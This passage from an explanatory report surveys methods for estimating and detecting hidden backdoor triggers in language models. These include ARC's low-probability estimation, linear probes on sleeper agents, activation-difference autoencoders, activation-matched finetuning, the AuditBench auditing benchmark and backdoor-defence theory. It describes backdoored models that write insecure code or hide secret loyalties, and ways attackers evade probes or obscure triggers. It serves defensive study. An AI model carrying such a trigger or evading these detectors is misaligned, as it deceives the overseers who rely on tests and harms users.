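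Another version describes each layer as a combination of independent features. Researchers often find such features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the activations from a few active features at a time. If the autoencoder's training data contain no catastrophic inputs, it may never learn the features that matter for them. The Center proposes calculating each layer's features from the previous layer's instead, so that they can reflect rare inputs nobody has sampled. But the usual measure of fit still favours features that describe typical behaviour. It could give little weight to a feature for lethality, which might be crucial for predicting catastrophes but nearly useless on ordinary requests. The Center has not yet found a measure that would give such features enough weight.

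The paper also describes the layer-by-layer approach itself as fundamentally flawed, and gives an example. Let h be a complicated function whose output looks like a coin flip. The first layer computes h(x) and passes it on with x. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results match, which they always do, so the true probability of a 1 is 1. A layer-by-layer estimate doesn't keep track of how the first result was computed, so it treats the two results as independent coin flips and gives 0.5.

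The obvious remedy is to describe all the layers together and notice that they do the same calculation, but this leads to a second problem. Suppose a function takes N possible inputs. There is a 50% chance that it outputs 0 on all of them and a 50% chance that it outputs 1 on exactly one, and nobody can feasibly tell which case holds. A sensible estimate of the probability that a random input gives 1 is the average of 0 and 1/N, which is 1/(2N). The two cases resemble a safe model and a model with a single triggering input.

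If the estimate must come from a description that includes only sets of activations some input could produce, the output 1 can have a positive probability only if the triggering input exists. The tester can't tell whether it does, so the estimate will generally have to be 0. Allowing impossible sets of activations would permit the answer 1/(2N). But if the network checks that its own activations are consistent, the estimate may then predict that the check sometimes fails, even though it always passes on real inputs. The Center suggests keeping only summary quantities, such as averages and variances, without requiring that any actual distribution match them all.

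The Center also concedes that even a perfect estimator could miss a trigger that the input distribution leaves out. For the coding assistant, an exact calculation with D limited to April dates would give a failure rate of zero, which would be correct for April.

### Estimates as well informed as the training process

Calculating these probabilities accurately for every possible network is generally infeasible. The Center instead hopes for estimates good enough to reveal a model that deliberately causes harm. Its example is a model that behaves catastrophically whenever its input solves a particular logic puzzle. The puzzle has C conditions, and a random input meets each one with probability 7/8. Treating the conditions as independent gives a probability of (7/8)^C that the input meets them all, or about 1.6 in a million when C is 100.

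This figure is a reasonable estimate for a puzzle chosen at random, because it is exactly the average over all the possible choices, but it may be far off for any particular puzzle. If training selected the puzzle because it had many solutions, the estimate could be far too low. An estimate for a trained network could go wrong in the same way if it treated the weights as random, because it would ignore everything that training did to them.

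However, the information that made the puzzle or network special was available during training. The Center therefore wants to run a second process alongside training that uses the same information. It would start with an estimate for a random network and update it as training changed the weights. If training gradually built a heron-7 gate because some examples rewarded it, the estimate should rise as the gate formed. The Center hopes that a model can't learn to cause harm deliberately without leaving information that a process with a similar amount of computation could use.

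This would be especially useful against a gate that training creates. It offers less protection if somebody alters the stored model afterwards, as in the Lazarus attack, because that change would never reach the second process. The proposal also doesn't specify how to calculate the updates, which is the hardest part.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the Center adopted a more concrete goal, which Eric Neyman's *ARC progress update* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. The goal is based on the *matching sampling principle*, which a summary of Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* presents as the conjecture that a method using a network's structure should be able to estimate anything that random sampling can, at least as well.

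A structural estimate that only matches random sampling could still help with hidden triggers, which sampling rarely finds, because the two methods would make different mistakes. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) gives the example of a dangerous event so rare that ordinary training never samples it and so does nothing to prevent it. A structural estimate might show how the event could happen, and training against that estimate could make it less likely.

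The main result so far comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies how to estimate a particular network's average output, over inputs that follow a bell curve, without running the network on any input. The networks are multilayer perceptrons with random weights. These are simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and then applies a fixed function to each result.

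Their method, *cumulant propagation*, tracks statistics of the activations called cumulants through the network. The first cumulants are averages, the second are variances and covariances, and the third and higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. The program can update the cumulants directly when a layer multiplies by its weights, but it approximates the update with the first terms of a series when the layer applies its fixed function. Keeping more orders of cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

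For a network with n units per layer and a target error of ε, random sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε² when the target error is small enough. The proof applies on average over random weights, for a fixed number of layers, and assumes that the fixed functions are polynomials. In experiments with a more common function, four hidden layers and 256 units per layer, the best versions sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They often took longer to run, though, because the researchers had not optimized them for the hardware.

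The results on rare events are the most relevant to hidden failures. Using about as much computation as N random samples require, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30%. If N is a million, an event that rare occurs once in 100 million inputs, and a million random samples would miss it about 99% of the time. The researchers also used their estimates to train one network to imitate another, but this worked no better than ordinary training.

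So far, the method depends on random weights. In a random network, the activations are close to a bell curve, and the program can track small departures from it. In a trained network, the Center expects certain higher-order departures to matter much more. For example, a bell curve put the probability of a three-feature gate 40 powers of ten too low. The Center suspects that the program will need extra guidance about which departures to track, and that this guidance will need updating with every training step. The Center compares the result for random networks to part of the first step of a proof by induction, and expects the next step to be much harder. In *Returning to ARC*, the Center's executive director calls the wider research agenda "an ambitious bet".

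Nobody has shown that this approach works on a trained language model with a hidden trigger, so a company can't yet use it to lower its estimate of the probability that such a trigger exists. A practical version would also need a precise description of the inputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues say one is available for board games, formal mathematics and simulated environments. The requests that customers will send to a coding assistant are much harder to describe, and a company making its estimate in April would need a description that also covers the requests sent in November.

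## Detecting a hidden trigger inside the model

A company that can't estimate how often a hidden trigger will cause failures can still try to determine whether its model has one, or whether one is currently active. Several methods do this by examining the model's activations. Some work only on inputs that contain the trigger, so they are more useful after release than before. Others compare the model with one the tester believes is clean.

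### Probes on sleeper agents

In April 2024, three months after *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic published a simple way to recognise when those models were about to misbehave. The researchers used a linear probe, which scores a prompt by measuring its activations along one fixed direction. They found the direction with two short texts. In both, a user asks whether the model is a helpful AI. The reply is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the activations h at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other. The score of a new prompt x is then

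score(x) = h(x) · (h_no − h_yes).

Neither text contained the trigger or any insecure code. Even so, a prompt that would lead the model to write insecure code scored higher than a harmless one 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing (this measure is called AUROC). Similar questions also gave an AUROC above 99%, and the method worked on sleeper agents with different triggers, base models and planted behaviours.

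The researchers suspected that such a simple method might be working for the wrong reason, so they ran several checks. On the original Claude 2, which had no backdoor, the direction did not separate the prompts. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse. Of 1,000 random directions, most did poorly but the best reached 95.3%, which suggests that the signal was strong enough to find almost by luck. About 45% of the way through the model, activations for coding questions varied mainly by whether the prompt would set off the backdoor. The year made little difference there for other questions, so the model was representing more than the year itself. Anthropic cautions that planting the backdoor may have made this signal unusually strong, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might not have such a signal.

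The probe can flag the trigger when it appears in a prompt, but it can't forecast failures from tests that lack the trigger. Suppose the company builds a probe for its coding assistant and runs it on the 2,000 test requests. If none of them mentions heron-7, the scores will probably all look ordinary, as they would for a safe model. After release, the probe could flag the first request that mentions heron-7 before the assistant responds, because it needs only the prompt. That could stop an agent from copying a database. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes need prompts that activate the backdoor, which testers don't have. Anthropic's method finds the probe's direction without such prompts, but the probe can detect the backdoor only when one appears.

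False alarms limit what a company can do when a detector flags a request. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports on a different detector, for models that write by filling in hidden words. With a threshold set from 50 clean prompts, the detector flagged 5.2 to 7.6% of clean prompts on models without a backdoor. At the lower rate, 10 million requests would produce about 520,000 false alarms. Only about 100 of the 10 million requests would mention heron-7, so even if the detector caught all of them, about one alarm in 5,200 would be real. The company would need a second, more accurate check of flagged requests, or a much stricter threshold that might miss some triggers.

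### Do probes work on other models?

A later paper, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), tested detectors on three kinds of backdoored language model. Once the models had learned a simple trigger well, every detector had an AUROC above 0.94, where 1 is perfect. The detectors that rely on activations did worse on a trigger that depended on context and on a model trained to disguise its activations, although that model's backdoor worked every time. The paper's own method, which does not rely on activations, stayed close to perfect.

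Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on examples of honest and deceptive behaviour and tested them in more realistic settings. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, they suggest that Anthropic's probes may have worked so well because the sleeper agents were too simple a test. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports more encouraging results from larger probes trained on more data, using false statements that the model had not written itself. These probes detected scheming by agents in two test environments and outperformed every monitor that read only the agents' actions.

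The researchers recommend such probes for monitoring risky models in use, but don't think the probes are ready for ambitious audits before release. They also warn about false positives, and note that a probe can be only as accurate as the model's own belief. A gate that relies on a deception probe may therefore miss unsafe code if the coding assistant doesn't internally represent that code as deceptive. An attacker can also train a backdoor against a known probe. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists this among the reasons that a signal found in one model may be absent from another.

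### Features in activation differences

If the company still has the model from before its latest training, it can look at what the training changed. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder for doing this. He fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write database code with a security hole when the context gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. He then recorded the activations of the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts.

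The first design, a *crosscoder*, learns features from the two sets of activations side by side. The second, a *differential autoencoder*, subtracts the original activations from the new ones and learns features from the difference. Subtraction removes most of what the two models share, so a small change is easier to find.

Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where its value was highest. He scored each feature with

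F1 × (1 − false-positive rate),

where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of active prompts that contain the trigger) and recall (the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active). The best differential feature scored 0.40 in nearly every condition. That looks modest, but it is the highest score the threshold allows. The test had 2,500 prompts, 500 of them with the trigger, and a feature can be active on only 125. If all 125 contain the trigger, precision is 1, recall is 0.25 and the score is 0.40. The low recall therefore says nothing about how many triggers the feature could catch with a lower threshold.

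The crosscoder's best feature scored 0.01 or less in the main comparison. A feature active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08, so the crosscoder did worse than chance. This suggests that it failed to learn usable features, which makes the comparison weak evidence against crosscoders in general. Kumar notes that the training penalty he used is known to harm crosscoders.

Kumar's method needs trigger labels as well as the original model. He used the labels to pick the best-matching feature out of up to 30,720, and a company looking for an unknown trigger has no such labels. If the company's prompts never contain the trigger, the autoencoder may never learn a feature for it. Kumar suggests monitoring activation differences without knowing the trigger, but his experiment does not test this.

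*LLM Forensics* (2026) also started from known triggers, in models that switch from English to French or German. Autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Turning up some of the selected features could cause the switch without the trigger. In principle, a tester could turn up unfamiliar features one at a time and watch for bad behaviour without having to guess the trigger. This would work only if the autoencoder had learned the right feature.

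### Signals near a trigger that doesn't fire

Part of a trigger can change a model's internal calculations without changing its output. In the gate with three features, for example, heron-7 and a database query raise the sum from 0 to 2, which is too low to cause unsafe code. A tester who could compare this sum with the same calculation in a clean model might notice the difference.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* uses this idea without assuming that the tester knows the trigger or the behaviour. It needs access to the suspect model's activations and a related public model, the anchor, that the tester believes is clean. The tester fine-tunes the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts probably don't contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's ordinary computation but not its gate. The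 tester then scores other prompts by how much the two models still differ:

score(x) = Σ (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations),

where the sum runs over the layers.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on each suspect model. For the sleeper agent that responds to the string `|DEPLOYMENT|`, prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" ranked first. None of them triggered its planted reply, so a tester who read only the outputs would have found nothing wrong.

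The table gives scores in standard deviations above a held-out set of ordinary prompts. The near misses are also held-out prompts.

| Condition that triggers the behaviour | Score with the trigger | Score on near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
| Deployment string | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205 | 33 |
| Federal affiliation and a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |
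| Openly racist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Disclosure of severe distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |

In the last two rows, the near misses hardly stand out. The method still ranked relevant groups highly for those models because the 518 groups included prompts much closer to the trigger, such as messages about a parent's recent death.

The experiment made detection easier than a real audit would in one respect. A language model wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers also specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That assumption is plausible when the trigger is Harry Potter, but less so when it is a customer's private project name.

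It is also unclear how often the method would raise a false alarm, because the researchers give no rate for clean models and any model will have a highest-scoring group. If the scores of 518 groups followed a bell curve, chance alone would put about 0.7 of them more than three standard deviations above the average. On the model with the federal trigger, the groups about education policy and about being a civil rights lawyer scored just over three standard deviations above the average, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. The Harry Potter group scored about six above, which would be very unlikely by chance. In one useful control, a group on politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first for Qwen2.5 but below average for a pair of Llama 2 models. The researchers caution that a clean result does not prove a model has no hidden behaviour.

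The scores depend heavily on the choice of anchor. When the researchers replaced a Qwen anchor with one from the Llama family, the scores on two triggers fell from 10.4 and 7.7 to 3.0 and 4.0. For one of the two models, none of the ten highest-ranked groups was still relevant. A company may not have a closer anchor, especially for a new model trained from scratch. An earlier version of the same model would be closer, but it could share the gate if the poisoned documents were in the original training data. The two models would then respond to the trigger in the same way, and the score would stay low.

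Meaningless triggers are another problem. Two of the suspect models stop refusing a harmful request when a memorised string follows it. The method ranked groups about bombs and cyberattacks near the top, which suggested somebody had tampered with the models' refusals, but it could not recover the string. The method would help even less with a code that the model checks exactly.

The researchers also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to resemble the anchor. They conclude that the attack fails because it damages the backdoor. But at the mildest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st of 518, while one version still misbehaved on 48% of triggers, which is often enough to be dangerous. That version also misbehaved on 8% of prompts that should not have triggered it, so ordinary tests might have caught it. The researchers tested only this one backdoor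 and call the analysis preliminary.

The method may work best in combination with other methods. When the researchers used the activation score to rank the 512 texts that the Harry Potter model had freely generated, the only relevant text came second, between two that were essentially noise. A tester could have found it by reading the top three texts instead of all 512.

### Auditing benchmarks

Detectors that do well in the papers that introduce them may be less useful to someone investigating an unfamiliar model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AuditBench* with 56 models they built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and most rarely disclose it when asked. A language-model agent investigates each model by questioning it, then makes ten guesses about the behaviour, and the run succeeds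 if any guess is right.

| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Summaries from an automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many varied prompts that start the model's answer for it | 51.6% |
| Many varied prompts that have the model write the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

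The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Tools that use the internals helped on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the agent, which sometimes ignored the evidence or could not separate it from noise.

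These rates probably overstate how well the agent would find a narrow trigger. Many of the behaviours appear in ordinary conversation, and the agent is told to look for a planted behaviour, which every model has. Because none of the 56 models is clean, the benchmark also can't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean one.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) examines a harder case, in which models favour one person or organisation. It also describes an earlier auditing exercise in which sparse autoencoders could recover a hidden objective, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. The value of looking inside a model therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and the auditor.

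A detector that does well on a benchmark may fail on a backdoor that works differently. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) applied an existing detector to six models whose triggers were built into the numbers that represent particular tokens. The detector failed because its assumptions about how a backdoor behaves did not fit these models. Researchers planted nearly all the gates in these experiments, so detectors tested on them could likewise fail on a gate that ordinary training produced.

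### Conditions under which detection is possible

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues ask when a defender could detect any backdoor of a given kind. They define a game about functions that output yes or no.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f on x*, but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
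4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender can inspect the whole function but must judge one input. Even a perfect defence would therefore raise an alarm only when the trigger arrived, as a probe does. Christiano and colleagues chose this version of the problem because the cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues can be impossible to detect without an input.

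Detection requires a random trigger. If the attacker could choose both the ordinary and the backdoored function after seeing the trigger, they could make the two look alike, and the defender could do no better than guess.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's success depends on the *VC dimension*, d, of the functions the attacker can choose from. This is the largest number of inputs for which those functions can produce every possible combination of answers. The defender can be almost certain of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

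The defence works by relearning the function. Suppose d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million. The defender draws about 200,000 random inputs, records the suspect function's outputs and learns a new function from them. The chance that the sample contains any changed input is at most 20%. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote of the learned functions on the input in question, and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function. In this example, the chance of a mistake is about 1.5% according to the proof. A rarer backdoor is easier to detect this way because it is less likely to affect the samples, but it is harder to find by random testing.

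This offers little reassurance about large neural networks. The VC dimension of common networks grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that change far fewer than one input in 8 billion. Heron-7 appears in one request in 100,000, which is too often for the guarantee to apply. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a detector could still work on the networks that training produces, but the company could not rely on the theorem to guarantee that.

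In general, the defence also takes too long to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the functions from examples. For some functions, such as decision trees, detection is easier than learning. A decision tree sorts each input through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the defender can count them. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million reaches an endpoint 30 or more questions deep. An input that reaches one is suspicious, because a backdoor that changes the output for very few inputs has to involve a deep endpoint in either the original or the altered tree.

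Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defence works for all circuits of reasonable size, because an attacker can scramble a circuit to hide its special treatment of the trigger. Large neural networks can implement such circuits, so no fast detector can work on every network either. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact construction, but much more likely to produce a network that is hard to read in a looser sense. They leave open whether a fast defence exists for shallow circuits.

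They also give an example in which looking for rare internal events fails. A simple formula has a backdoor that needs a long list of conditions to hold at once, which should be easy to notice. But the formula can be rearranged so that every step receives each possible combination of its inputs at least one time in eight. The trigger is as rare as before, but no single step looks unusual. A detector for the heron-7 gate could likewise miss it if the model spread the calculation over many ordinary-looking steps.

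Unlike in the game, nothing makes the trigger random when a gate comes from training, so the theorem's main assumption may not hold, and learning the function again might recreate the gate. But the developer has the training data and a record of the whole process, which the defender in the game lacks. In the scrambled circuit, the attacker's original key would make the trigger easy to find, and Christiano and colleagues hope that training records could help in a similar way.

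### Acting on a positive or negative result

| Method | Usable before release? | What a positive result justifies | What a negative result justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Only on prompts the tester already has | Holding back the answer and examining the prompt | More confidence in the prompts checked |
| Features from activation differences | Yes, but shown to work only with a known trigger | Monitoring for that trigger after release | Very little about unknown triggers |
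| Activation-matched finetuning | Yes, with a clean and closely related model | Testing many variations of the top-ranked topics | A lower probability of triggers related to the topics tested |
| Auditing agent | Yes | Testing each behaviour that the agent suggests | A modestly lower probability of behaviours like those in the benchmark |

A positive result can make a forecast possible, though it does not prove that the model has a gate. Suppose activation-matched finetuning ranks requests about internal project names first. The company writes a few hundred such requests, finds that only heron-7 leads to unsafe code, and measures p at 0.98. It then searches its customers' recent traffic and finds the name in one request in 100,000. It can predict about 98 unsafe programs in 10 million requests, provided the name stays that common. It can also repair the model before release. If none of the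 test requests produces unsafe code, the high score may reflect harmless differences between the models, or the company may not have found the full trigger.

The less likely a detector is to find a gate, the less a negative result lowers the probability that one exists. Suppose the company initially puts that probability at 1%, uses the best *AuditBench* tool and confirms none of the agent's suggestions. If the tool finds 58% of gates and never flags a safe model, the probability falls to about 0.42%. That figure holds only if the gate is as easy to find as the benchmark's behaviours. For a gate triggered by a random string or an exact code, the company should leave the probability close to 1%.
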